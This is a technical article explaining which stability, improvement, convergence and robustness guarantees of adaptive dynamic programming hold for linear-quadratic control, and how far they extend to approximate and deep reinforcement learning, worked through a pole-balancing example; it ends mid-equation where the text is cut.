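# Which adaptive dynamic programming guarantees survive function approximation and scale

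## The control problem, policy iteration and six guarantees

Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) is a family of control engineering methods that learn a feedback controller from data. An ADP method estimates the current controller's long-run cost, uses that estimate to choose a better controller, and repeats. Deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind superhuman Go programs and simulated robots that run, uses the same loop with neural networks and sampled data. For linear systems with quadratic cost, control engineers have proved that every controller in the sequence is stable and that the sequence converges to the best one. Those proofs assume exact values and a narrow class of systems, and deep reinforcement learning usually meets neither condition. Each guarantee has to be checked separately to see how much of it still holds for a large learned controller.

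### The control problem

A standard example is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls if left alone, so the controller has to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins discuss a version in which the learner receives only a failure signal, which arrives when the pole passes a critical angle or the cart hits the end of the track.

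The state $x_k$ at time step $k$ holds four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action $u_k$ is the push. Together they fix the next state, and this rule is the dynamical system:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).$$

Control engineers usually add a disturbance term to $f$, while reinforcement learning researchers treat the next state as a random draw. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. Control engineers call it a feedback controller.

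The designer also picks a running cost $g(x,u) \ge 0$, for instance the squares of all four state variables plus the square of the push. With position measured from the middle of the track and angle from the vertical, this cost is zero only when the cart rests in the middle, the pole stands upright and still, and nobody pushes. The infinite-horizon objective adds up this cost for ever. The total, as a function of the starting state, is the value function of the policy:

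$$V^\pi(x_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} g(x_k, \pi(x_k)).$$

A second value function, $Q^\pi(x,u)$, is the total cost of taking action $u$ first in state $x$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $V^*(x)$ is the lowest cost any policy can achieve from $x$. Control engineers minimise cost, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly maximise reward, which is negative cost.

### Policy iteration and value iteration

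Nobody can add up an infinite sum term by term. The way round this is the Bellman equation, which uses the fact that the cost from here equals the cost of this step plus the cost from wherever the step leads:

$$V^\pi(x) = g(x,\pi(x)) + V^\pi\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big), \qquad V^*(x) = \min_u \big[\, g(x,u) + V^*(f(x,u)) \,\big].$$

The left-hand equation describes one fixed policy and the right-hand one the optimum. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) treats the problem in this deterministic, undiscounted form, a common starting point for ADP.

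Policy iteration alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation solves the left-hand equation for the current policy $\pi_k$. Policy improvement then picks, in every state, the action that looks best under the result:

$$\pi_{k+1}(x) \in \arg\min_u \big[\, g(x,u) + V^{\pi_k}(f(x,u)) \,\big].$$

The old policy's action is always among the options, so taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy costs no more than following the old policy throughout. The same argument applies at each later step.

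Value iteration skips the full evaluation. It starts from some guess $V_0$ and applies the Bellman update again and again:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min_u \big[\, g(x,u) + V_k(f(x,u)) \,\big].$$

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that policy iteration takes a lot of computation because it must fully evaluate each policy before improving it. Value iteration takes less computation per step but may need many steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ronald Howard proposed policy iteration in 1960 because value iteration converges slowly on problems of indefinite duration. Both methods are special cases of a scheme that evaluates the current policy with $m$ Bellman updates, where $m=1$ gives value iteration and $m=\infty$ gives policy iteration. Bertsekas reports that moderate values of $m$ above 1 usually work best.

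A simplified version of the pole illustrates both. The state is a single number, the tilt $x$, which doubles at each step unless a push $u$ counteracts it: $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$, with running cost $x^2+u^2$. Start policy iteration from $u=-1.5x$, which halves the tilt each step. Evaluation gives $V(x) = 3.25x^2(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots) \approx 4.333x^2$. Improvement gives the new policy $u=-1.625x$, whose value is about $4.2364x^2$. The optimum is $(2+\sqrt5)x^2 \approx 4.2361x^2$, so the policy is nearly optimal after one round.

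Value iteration from $V_0=0$ produces the coefficients 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.231 as it converges to the same optimum. The best policy under $V_0$ is not to push at all, so the pole falls. The best policy under $V_1$ is $u=-x$, which holds the tilt constant. The policies bring the pole back up only from $V_2$ onwards. Policy iteration, by contrast, needs a starting policy with finite total cost. The policy $u=-0.5x$ lets the tilt grow by half at each step, so its total cost is infinite and the improvement step has no finite values to compare.

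### Value functions as proofs of stability

A policy is stabilising if the state returns to the target from every starting point in a stated region. The standard way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. It is like the energy left in a swinging pendulum with friction. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) stress that such functions are hard to construct and that much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades has been devoted to constructing them.

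Dynamic programming can supply one as a by-product. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$V^\pi(x_{k+1}) - V^\pi(x_k) = -g(x_k,\pi(x_k)),$$

so the value function of a policy falls at each step by exactly the running cost. If that cost is positive away from the target and the total is finite, the value function is (under mild continuity conditions) a Lyapunov function for its own policy. This is the hinge on which most ADP stability proofs turn.

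The converse does not hold, because a stable policy can have infinite cost. Bertsekas gives an example in which the state moves from $1/m$ to $1/(m+1)$ at cost $1/m$. The state converges to zero, but the costs form the harmonic series, which has no finite sum.

### Two fields from one recursion

ADP and reinforcement learning share most of their early history. Barto and colleagues trace the first use of this type of learning rule to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, and credit Paul Werbos with first proposing such rules within dynamic programming, in 1977. Werbos called the approach heuristic dynamic programming, and his *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (1998) dates one design to a 1971 doctoral proposal. The 1983 pole-balancing learner had the actor-critic structure that both fields still use. The actor holds the policy and chooses the push, while the critic learns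 a value function and turns the rare failure signal into an evaluation at every moment.

Other names for ADP followed, including neuro-dynamic programming, which Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis used as the title of their 1996 book. *Reinforcement learning and adaptive dynamic programming for feedback control* (Lewis and Vrabie, 2009) presented ADP to control engineers as a practical way to implement reinforcement learning.

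The fields differed in their aims. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divided control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the system must follow a reference, and the main issue is stability. In optimal control, the objective need not include a reference, and the main issue is constrained optimisation. They placed reinforcement learning in the second class. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that Vernade and colleagues use as their example, also belongs there, because the usual task is to run as far as possible in a fixed time, with no trajectory to follow. If the runner falls, it loses some reward and the simulator resets.

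Failure does more harm in a real plant than in simulation. Murray, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, observed that a good approximation most of the time is enough for many applications, but a control system "must be stable all of the time". They wanted stability at each step of learning as well as convergence at the end, and illustrated their algorithm on flight control. Jiang, Bian and Gao (2020), in *Learning-Based Control*, also name stability and robustness as the fundamental difference between their approach and reinforcement learning. They object that convergence analyses in reinforcement learning commonly assume the controlled process has a steady-state distribution, while few results ensure that it does. For an unstable plant, ensuring this is most of the problem. The review by Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), *Reinforcement learning for control*,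 described how to reconcile the two aims as an open question.

### The six guarantees

Six properties recur in the theory of ADP, under various names. A method can have some of them without the others.

1. Stability of every policy. Each policy that the method produces, including those in the middle of learning, brings the state back to the target from a stated region. Policy iteration on the one-number pole has this property from its stabilising start; value iteration from zero does not.

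2. Improvement at every step. The new policy costs no more than the old one from any state: $V^{\pi_{k+1}}(x) \le V^{\pi_k}(x)$ for all $x$. A lower average over starting states is a weaker property, because the average can fall while some states get worse.

3. Convergence to the optimum. The values of the successive policies, or the value estimates themselves, approach $V^*$. Improvement alone does not imply this, since a sequence can improve for a while and then stop short.

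4. Fast rate. In the best case the error after a step is at most a constant times the square of the error before it, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits each time. On the one-number pole, a single round of policy iteration cut the error in the coefficient from 0.097 to 0.0003. Value iteration, close to the optimum, cuts its error by a factor of about seven per step.

5. Bounded weights during learning. The adjustable numbers inside the actor and the critic stay within fixed limits while learning runs. This is separate from the stability of the plant, and Werbos keeps the two apart: a critic that had converged to the right weights would serve as a Lyapunov function, but the rule that adapts the weights may itself be unstable on the way there.

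6. Tolerance of small errors. A slightly wrong value estimate, a little measurement noise or a light gust of wind does only a little harm. For the plant, the formal version is input-to-state stability: bounded small disturbances cause only bounded small deviations from the equilibrium. For the learning process, it means that small errors in each evaluation leave the final policy close to the optimum.

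### What changes in deep reinforcement learning

Exact policy iteration needs a value for every state, and the pole has infinitely many states. Function approximation instead represents the value function with a limited number of parameters. For the pole, a critic might use ten weights, one for each square and pairwise product of the four state variables. A deep network may have millions of weights and can take camera images as input. However, Buşoniu and colleagues point out that many of the "neural networks" in the ADP literature adapt only one linear layer. Proofs about these networks are therefore about weights on fixed features.

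Deep reinforcement learning also replaces the known rule $f$ with samples, and the full evaluation with small corrections. After observing a state $x$, a reward $r$ and a next state $x'$, the temporal-difference rule that Barto and colleagues describe changes the critic's weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \hat V_w(x') - \hat V_w(x) \,\big]\,\nabla_w \hat V_w(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The target, $r+\gamma\hat V_w(x')$, contains the estimate that the rule is trying to correct. This is bootstrapping: the learner revises its value for the pole's present angle using its own guess about the angle a moment later. The actor usually changes a little at a time as well, so the critic is always evaluating a policy that is about to move.

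Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data gathered by another, such as estimating the value of smooth balancing from a log of random shoves. ADP methods do this too. One described by Jiang and colleagues adds exploration noise to the plant's input while evaluating a different, noise-free policy. The noise is meant to ensure persistence of excitation, the condition that the data vary enough in every direction to identify all the weights. In deep reinforcement learning, off-policy data also come from experience replay, which stores transitions and trains on them repeatedly, long after the policy that produced them has changed.

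The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies the cost or reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With bounded rewards, it keeps every value finite whether or not the system is stable, which helps learning but makes stability harder to prove. On the one-number pole with $\gamma=0.2$, the policy of never pushing has the finite value $5x^2$ even though the tilt doubles at every step. Without discounting, a finite cost would rule out such growth.

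In 1991 Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how convergence guarantees extend to approximate value functions, even those linear in their parameters. Researchers have since shown that combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make value estimates diverge. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists assuming that convergence for tables carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

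### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. But those assumptions may be impossible to check on a real plant or false for a network of practical size.

Bertsekas gives a two-state counterexample in which staying in state 1 costs nothing and moving to the terminal state 0 costs 1, so the best policy is to stay. If policy iteration starts from the policy that moves, state 1 has value 1. Staying then also appears to cost 1, so the two options tie and the algorithm may stop at the policy that moves. The example violates the condition that every state outside the terminal set has positive optimal cost, which shows that this condition cannot simply be dropped. It does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

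Simulations can measure that frequency, but only for the systems, starting states and settings that the experimenter picked. Balancing a hundred poles is good evidence that a method will balance similar ones, but it doesn't prove that the method will balance the next one. Large training runs test methods at sizes that no theorem yet covers, and a successful run shows that a method can work at that size. The usual measure is return, which can reach a high level even when training passes through a long series of unstable policies.

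Verification checks by computation that a Lyapunov function or similar certificate holds for a finished controller throughout a stated region. The result can be as rigorous as a theorem, but it covers only that controller and that model of the plant. Verification applies regardless of how the controller was produced, so it doesn't show whether the training method would produce a stable controller again.

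## What is proved for linear systems with quadratic cost

The best-understood case in ADP is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic running cost:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad g(x,u) = x^\top S x + u^\top R u.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state moves without a push, and $B$ describes the effect of a push. The designer chooses $S$ and $R$, which set the penalties for being away from the target and for pushing. The one-number pole, $x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, is a very small example. The real cart and pole is nonlinear, and engineers treat it as an LQR problem by approximating its dynamics as linear near the upright position.

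LQR is tractable because linear policies have quadratic value functions. If the policy $u=-Kx$ is stabilising, its total cost from state $x$ is $x^\top P_K x$ for some matrix $P_K$, and the best policy is also linear. Policy iteration therefore needs to track only a few numbers, although there are infinitely many states. For the cart and pole, the gain $K$ has four entries and $P_K$ has ten distinct ones.

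### Policy iteration on matrices

Kleinman published the method for continuous time in 1968, and Hewer for discrete time in 1971. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate Hewer's version. It starts from a stabilising gain $K_1$. Policy evaluation solves the Lyapunov equation

$$P_i = S + K_i^\top R K_i + (A-BK_i)^\top P_i (A-BK_i)$$

for $P_i$. This is the Bellman equation of the current policy with the state cancelled from both sides, and it is linear in the unknown $P_i$. Policy improvement then solves a second linear equation, this time for the next gain:

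$$(R + B^\top P_i B)\,K_{i+1} = B^\top P_i A.$$

Hewer proved that every $K_i$ is stabilising, that $P_1 \ge P_2 \ge \dots \ge P^*$, and that $P_i$ and $K_i$ converge to the optimal $P^*$ and $K^*$. Here $P_1 \ge P_2$ means that $x^\top P_1 x \ge x^\top P_2 x$ for every state $x$, so the cost from any starting state never rises from one iteration to the next. The theorem assumes that the inputs can steer the state anywhere (controllability), that every motion of the state affects the cost (observability), and that the user supplies a stabilising $K_1$. Pang, Bian and Jiang (2020), in *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, restate Kleinman's theorem, which has the same conclusions for systems that obey differential equations.

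### Why the next gain is stabilising and cheaper

Take a stabilising gain $K$ with cost matrix $P$, and let $L$ be the gain that the update computes from $P$. Suppose the controller uses some gain $M$ for one step and then goes back to $K$. The total cost is a quadratic function of $M$ with its minimum at $M=L$. Completing the square, and comparing $M=L$ with $M=K$, gives

$$S + L^\top R L + (A-BL)^\top P (A-BL) = P - (K-L)^\top (R+B^\top P B)(K-L).$$

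The left side is the cost of using $L$ once and $K$ from then on. The right side is the old cost minus a saving that cannot be negative. Rearranged, the same identity reads

$$(A-BL)^\top P (A-BL) - P = -S - L^\top R L - (K-L)^\top (R+B^\top P B)(K-L).$$

The left side is the change in $x^\top P x$ over one step under the new gain. If $S$ is positive definite, the right side is negative for every state except zero. The old value function therefore falls along every trajectory of the new policy, so it is a Lyapunov function for that policy and $L$ is stabilising. Any value function of this kind is a Lyapunov function for its own policy, but in LQR it is also one for the next policy, even before that policy is evaluated. On the one-number pole, the value function for the gain 1.5 is $4.333x^2$, and it falls by $3.724x^2$ in one step under the next gain, 1.625.

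The saving recurs at every later step. Subtracting the new policy's Lyapunov equation from the first identity and summing over time gives

$$P - P_L = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \big((A-BL)^j\big)^\top (K-L)^\top (R+B^\top P B)(K-L)(A-BL)^j.$$

Every term in the sum is positive semidefinite, so $P_L \le P$. The sum is finite because $L$ is stabilising, so the proof must establish stability before improvement.

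A decreasing sequence that stays above $P^*$ must have a limit. At the limit the update changes nothing, so the limit satisfies the Riccati equation, the Bellman equation for the optimum in LQR:

$$P = S + A^\top P\,(A-BL), \qquad (R+B^\top P B)\,L = B^\top P A.$$

As before, $L$ is the gain the update computes from $P$. The only positive definite solution is $P^*$. By the same ordering, every $P_i$ lies between $P^*$ and $P_1$, so the weights stay bounded.

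### Why the error is squared

Running the same algebra with the optimal gain in place of the old one gives

$$P_{i+1} - P^* = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \big((A-BK_{i+1})^j\big)^\top (K_{i+1}-K^*)^\top (R+B^\top P^* B)(K_{i+1}-K^*)(A-BK_{i+1})^j.$$

The gain error appears twice in each term, so a gain that is off by a small amount $e$ raises the cost by an amount proportional to $e^2$. The gain $K_{i+1}$ is a smooth function of $P_i$, so close to the optimum its error is at most proportional to the error in $P_i$. Together these facts give

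$$\|P_{i+1}-P^*\| \le c\,\|P_i-P^*\|^2.$$

The constant $c$ can be large. If the controlled system is barely stable, the powers of $A-BK_{i+1}$ shrink slowly and the sum is long.

Squared errors are characteristic of Newton's method, which solves an equation by following its tangent to zero. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Kleinman's gain update is a Newton step on the Riccati equation, and the same is true in discrete time. For the one-number pole, the Riccati equation becomes $F(P) = 1 - P + 4P/(1+P) = 0$. At $P=4.3333$, the function equals $-0.0833$ and has slope $-0.8594$. The tangent crosses zero at $4.23636$, which is the value that policy iteration computes next.

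| Round | Gain | Cost coefficient $P$ | Error in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.333333 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 4.236364 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1.618056 | 4.236068 | 0.000000003 |

The optimum is $2+\sqrt5$, with a gain of about 1.618034. Here $c$ is about 0.03.

### Value iteration and the margin for error

Value iteration repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Riccati equation. On the one-number pole, starting from $P=0$, its first two gains, 0 and 1, do not stabilise, and the third is 1.5, the gain from which policy iteration started above. Starting from zero, its $k$-th estimate is the lowest possible cost over $k$ steps, which is finite for any plant. Value iteration can pass through non-stabilising policies because it never computes their infinite-horizon cost.

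Policy iteration fails when it starts from $P=0$. The first gain is 0, and the Lyapunov equation for it still has a solution, $P=-1/3$, which can't be a cost because a sum of squares can't be negative. If a program continues anyway, the iteration converges to $2-\sqrt5 \approx -0.236$, the other root of the Riccati equation, and the negative sign of $P$ is the only warning. The gain there is about $-0.618$, which pushes the pole in the direction it is already falling.

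Song, Wu and Iannelli (2024), in *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration*, compared the starting points from which the two methods converge. Value iteration converges from any positive semidefinite $P_0$. Policy iteration converges from any $P_0$ that lies above $P^*$ or in a neighbourhood of $P^*$ small enough that every matrix in it yields a stabilising gain. In their simulation of a slightly unstable three-state system, both methods converged from $P_0=2P^*$, but only value iteration converged from $P_0=0$. Policy iteration also converged from $0.5P^*$ and $0.7P^*$, although from $0.5P^*$ the error decreased steadily only after the first step. They prove that the neighbourhood exists but have no general formula for its size.

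For the one-number pole, an estimate $P$ produces the gain $2P/(1+P)$, which multiplies the tilt by $2/(1+P)$ at each step. The tilt therefore shrinks only if $P$ is above 1. An estimate of 0.9 yields a destabilising gain, although the true value is about 4.24. An estimate of 1.1 yields a stabilising gain whose cost coefficient is 22.6. Underestimating the future cost makes the control too weak, which does the most harm when the plant is unstable. Overestimating it does much less harm. An estimate of 100 gives a gain of 1.98 and a cost only 16% above the optimum.

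### Learning the matrices from data

The Lyapunov equation contains $A$ and $B$, which the engineer may not know. Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto showed in 1994 how to run policy iteration without them. Their method learns the Q-function, which in LQR is also quadratic:

$$Q^K(x,u) = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^\top H \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{bmatrix} S + A^\top P A & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & R + B^\top P B \end{bmatrix}.$$

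The next gain is $H_{uu}^{-1}H_{ux}$, where $H_{uu}$ and $H_{ux}$ are the lower right and lower left blocks of $H$, so improving the policy requires only $H$, not a model. With products of states and inputs as features and the entries of $H$ as their weights, the Q-function of every linear stabilising policy can be represented exactly. The Bellman update also turns each quadratic into another quadratic. This property, called Bellman completeness, is a large part of why learning from off-policy data is safe here.

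Each observed transition from $x$ under input $u$ to $x'$ gives one equation:

$$Q^K(x,u) = g(x,u) + Q^K(x', -Kx').$$

The equation is linear in the entries of $H$. For the one-number pole, $H$ has three distinct entries, so three well-chosen transitions are enough to determine them. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know that $A=2$ wants to evaluate the gain 1.5. The engineer tries the pushes 0, $-1$ and $-2$ from tilt 1, records the next tilts 2, 1 and 0, and computes the costs 1, 2 and 5. The three equations have one solution, $H_{xx}=18.333$, $H_{ux}=8.667$ and $H_{uu}=5.333$. The improved gain is $8.667/5.333=1.625$, the same as the gain computed with the model.

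This works because the pushes vary independently of the tilt. If the engineer had only run the policy $u=-1.5x$, every transition would have produced a multiple of the same equation in three unknowns. The data would have determined the cost of the policy, 4.333, but not the effect of pushing differently. The general form of this requirement is called persistence of excitation. For the cart and pole, $H$ has 15 distinct entries, and noise-free data from a fixed linear policy can determine at most ten independent combinations of them.

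Engineers usually create the variation by adding noise or a sum of sine waves to the input. This excitation disturbs the plant, which the controller is meant to keep still. A good regulator also drives the state towards zero, where the data carry little information. Pang and Jiang tested different noise levels on a simulated system with three states. Their learning method worked best when the exploration noise had a variance of 10 or more, compared with 1 for the random disturbance in the plant.

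Jiang and Jiang solved the continuous-time problem in 2012. Their method uses the fact that, for any input $u$ whatsoever,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, x^\top P_i x = -x^\top (S + K_i^\top R K_i)x + 2(u+K_i x)^\top R K_{i+1} x.$$

Integrating over short intervals removes the derivative and leaves linear equations in the entries of $P_i$ and $K_{i+1}$ together. The same recording of states and inputs can be used in every round, because the equations don't contain the unknown $A$ and $B$, and the current gain is known. The excitation condition is that the matrix of recorded integrals has rank $n(n+1)/2 + mn$ for $n$ states and $m$ inputs, which is 14 for the cart and pole. An engineer can check this before using the data. If the condition holds and there is no noise, the method reproduces Kleinman's sequence exactly, so all his guarantees apply. The equations may still be numerically ill-conditioned even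 when the rank condition holds.

### When every evaluation is slightly wrong

Real data contain disturbances, so each evaluation yields a slightly inaccurate matrix. With these errors, completing the square no longer guarantees that each step lowers the cost. Pang and Jiang ask whether Hewer's conclusions still hold in some form. They treat policy iteration as a dynamical system in which the current cost matrix is the state, the round number is time, and the evaluation error is a disturbance. Whether policy iteration tolerates errors then depends on whether this system is input-to-state stable at the equilibrium $P^*$.

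Let $\Delta_i$ be the error in round $i$ in a matrix closely related to $H$, with the same blocks for computing the gain. Pang and Jiang prove that for any stabilising starting gain $K_1$ and any target accuracy $\varepsilon$, there is a bound $\delta > 0$ such that if $\|\Delta_i\| < \delta$ in every round, then every gain is stabilising, all the matrices stay bounded, and the cost matrices end up within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$. If the errors also tend to zero, the cost matrices converge to $P^*$. The theorem requires $S$ to be positive definite.

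The proof begins near the optimum. The squared-error property implies that an exact round shrinks a small error by at least some factor $\sigma<1$, and a disturbed round adds at most a constant $c_3$ times the disturbance. Repeating this bound gives

$$\|P_i - P^*\| \le \sigma^i \|P_0-P^*\| + \frac{c_3}{1-\sigma}\, \sup_k \|\Delta_k\|.$$

The first term decays, and the second is proportional to the worst evaluation error. From a distant start, exact policy iteration reaches the neighbourhood of $P^*$ in a finite number of rounds. If the errors during those rounds are small enough, the disturbed sequence remains stabilising and stays close enough to the exact one to reach the neighbourhood too, where the bound above applies. Before then, a policy can have a higher cost than the previous one, but under the error limits in the proof, the norm of the cost matrix never exceeds six times its initial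 value.

The bound $\delta$ depends on $K_1$ as well as on $\varepsilon$. Pang and Jiang use continuity and compactness arguments to prove that a positive $\delta$ exists, but they don't give its numerical value, and the proof doesn't make it easy to calculate. An engineer who knows that the evaluation error is at most 0.01 therefore cannot look up whether that is small enough.

The proof does contain a formula for a single round. With weights scaled so that $S$ and $R$ are at least the identity, the next gain is stabilising if

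$$\|\Delta_i\| < \frac{1}{m(\sqrt n + \|K_i\|)^2 + m(\sqrt n + \|K_{i+1}\|)^2}.$$

For the one-number pole at gain 1.5, this comes to about 0.076. The smallest error that destabilises the next gain is about thirty times larger, at 2.4. It underestimates $H_{uu}$, so the controller pushes too hard and overshoots. Underestimating the cost matrix makes the controller push too weakly, while errors in separate entries of $H$ can destabilise it by making it push either too weakly or too hard.

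Pang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for continuous time and applied it to Jiang and Jiang's algorithm with an unknown disturbance acting on the plant. They simulated a two-state chemical reactor model from starting gains near to and far from the optimum, at two disturbance levels that differed by a factor of fifty. Every gain in the four runs stabilised the system, and the final error grew with the disturbance. Song and colleagues extended the analysis to value iteration with errors in the estimates of $A$ and $B$. Their theorems apply when the iteration starts near the optimum. In simulation, an error remained at the end if the model error lasted, but not if it faded away.

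### How much data is enough

Krauth, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give quantitative results for learning when random noise disturbs the plant at every step. The noise makes the total cost infinite, so they minimise the average cost per step. They report that the only earlier guarantee for approximate policy iteration on LQR was Bradtke's, which holds in the limit of unlimited data and without process noise.

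Their algorithm starts from a stabilising gain $K_0$ and collects a fresh trajectory for each evaluation by running the plant under $K_0$ plus injected noise, so the intermediate gains never control the plant during learning. It estimates $H$ by least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves a linear system built from all the transitions at once. With $n$ states and $d$ inputs, and up to constants and logarithms, a trajectory of length $(n+d)^3/\varepsilon^2$ per evaluation and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds of improvement are enough to ensure, with high probability, that every gain in the sequence is stabilising and the last one is within $\varepsilon$ of $K^*$.

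Exact policy iteration doubles the number of correct digits with each round, but this fast rate matters much less in this setting because sampling noise limits the accuracy. One more correct digit takes a hundred times as much data. Krauth and colleagues found that extra rounds don't necessarily help. The required data also scale with the inverse fourth power of the level of noise injected for excitation, so halving that level requires sixteen times as much data.

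The constants in the bound are far too large for planning an experiment. One factor is the 42nd power of a ratio that depends on the plant and the starting gain. For the one-number pole at gain 1.5, the ratio is 53, so this factor alone exceeds $10^{72}$. Krauth and colleagues chose conservative constants to keep the formula short. In their simulations of a system with three states, policy iteration came close to the best of the model-free methods within a million time steps. The theorem is useful for showing how the data requirement grows with dimension, accuracy and noise.

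Using fresh data in each round also simplifies the proof, because the gain being evaluated is then independent of the data. The original form of the algorithm reuses a single batch, a case Krauth and colleagues left open. Pang and Jiang later proved that a related method that reuses its data converges as the batch size grows without limit. They ran it 100 times at each of several batch sizes between 200 and a million. The fraction of runs in which every gain was stabilising rose to one as the batches grew.

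Policy iteration from data has good guarantees in LQR, but it isn't the most data-efficient method. Krauth and colleagues found that learning $A$ and $B$ first and then solving the Riccati equation took less data than any model-free method they tried. When the controller must perform while it learns, they prove that the extra cost of their adaptive policy iteration over the optimal controller grows at most like $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ steps, while model-based methods achieve $T^{1/2}$.

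### Policy gradient

Much of deep reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly, by moving its parameters in the direction that lowers the average cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed this approach in LQR. The objective is the expected cost over a random starting state, $C(K) = \mathbb{E}\,[x_0^\top P_K x_0]$, and its gradient is

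$$\nabla C(K) = 2\big[(R+B^\top P_K B)K - B^\top P_K A\big]\Sigma_K, \qquad \Sigma_K = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} x_t x_t^\top.$$

The bracket is zero exactly when policy improvement would leave the gain unchanged. $\Sigma_K$ measures how much the trajectories visit each direction of the state space.

Gradient descent has no obvious right to succeed here, because the objective is not convex. With three or more states, Fazel and colleagues show, two gains can both have finite cost while the gain halfway between them has infinite cost. What rescues the method is a property called gradient domination:

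$$C(K) - C(K^*) \le \lambda \,\|\nabla C(K)\|^2.$$

A gain with zero gradient must therefore be optimal, so descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The inequality requires starting states that cover every direction. Otherwise $\Sigma_K$ can be singular, and the gradient can vanish at a gain that performs poorly in a direction the visited states do not cover. Persistence of excitation addresses much the same problem in the value-based methods.

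The step size must be small enough to keep the gain stabilising, because the cost becomes infinite at the boundary of stability. On the one-number pole, the stabilising gains lie between 1 and 3. At gain 1.5 the derivative of the cost is $-1.78$ for a starting tilt of 1, so a step size of 0.05 moves the gain to 1.59, while a step size of 1 moves it to 3.28 and destabilises the pole. Fazel and colleagues prove that from any stabilising start, a small enough constant step size brings the cost within any chosen distance of the optimum, and the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step. This guarantee covers only the average cost over starting states, so it is weaker than Hewer's, which guarantees improvement from every state.

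Policy iteration is also a gradient method. Rescaling the gradient by the inverses of $R+B^\top P_K B$ and $\Sigma_K$ gives the Gauss–Newton method, and a full step of it is Hewer's update. Fazel and colleagues' bound for that step holds from any stabilising start, including those far from the optimum, where the squared-error bound gives little information. For the one-number pole, it guarantees that each round cuts the excess cost to at most 15% of its previous value, and the first round actually cut it to 0.3%.

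Their theorem also covers learning without a model. The learner perturbs the gain at random, simulates each perturbed gain for a finite number of steps, and estimates the gradient from the costs. The number and length of simulations that suffice are polynomial in the dimension, the accuracy and the properties of the plant. The learner must still start from a stabilising gain, and Fazel and colleagues suggest that any local search method may have this requirement.

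Robustness was listed as an open problem in 2018, but Cui and colleagues have since proved that standard gradient descent, the natural gradient and the Gauss–Newton method all tolerate small errors in continuous-time LQR. If the error in each update stays below a fixed limit and the step size is suitably small, the gain remains stabilising from any stabilising initial gain and settles near the optimum. The error limit does not depend on the initial gain, unlike the bound $\delta$ for inexact policy iteration. But their Gauss–Newton step size is at most a quarter of the full step and shrinks when the current cost is high, so the result does not cover Hewer's or Kleinman's full update.

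Larger errors can make the method fail. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the plant is $\dot x = u$ with cost $x^2+u^2$. The gradient at gain $K$ is $(K^2-1)/(2K^2)$, which never exceeds one half, so a constant error greater than one half can make the gain grow without limit. They also simulated a linearised cart and pole. With small errors, standard gradient descent came close to the optimum after about 15,000 updates, and the other two methods after about 500. With errors twenty times as large, all three methods produced a destabilising gain and the runs stopped.

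### When the controller sees only part of the state

All these theorems assume that the controller observes the full state. Suppose a camera on the cart reports only the angle of the pole. A pole at five degrees may be swinging back towards the vertical or falling fast, and the future cost differs greatly between the two cases. No function of the angle alone can equal the value function, so the quadratic features are no longer exact. The improvement step also fails, because the gain it computes generally needs measurements that the controller doesn't have. If the designer restricts the search to gains that use only the angle, usually no single gain minimises the one-step cost for every state, so the completing-the-square proof of stability no longer applies.

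Policy gradient can still run, since it needs only a cost to reduce, but it loses its global guarantee. With full observation the set of stabilising gains is in one piece; Cui and colleagues use the fact that it has the topology of an ordinary Euclidean space. Partial observation can break it apart. Consider the plant $\dddot w = 8w + u$ with a sensor that reports only the combination $y = \ddot w + \dot w + 6w$, and the policy $u=-fy$. The controlled system obeys

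$$\dddot w + f\ddot w + f\dot w + (6f-8)w = 0,$$

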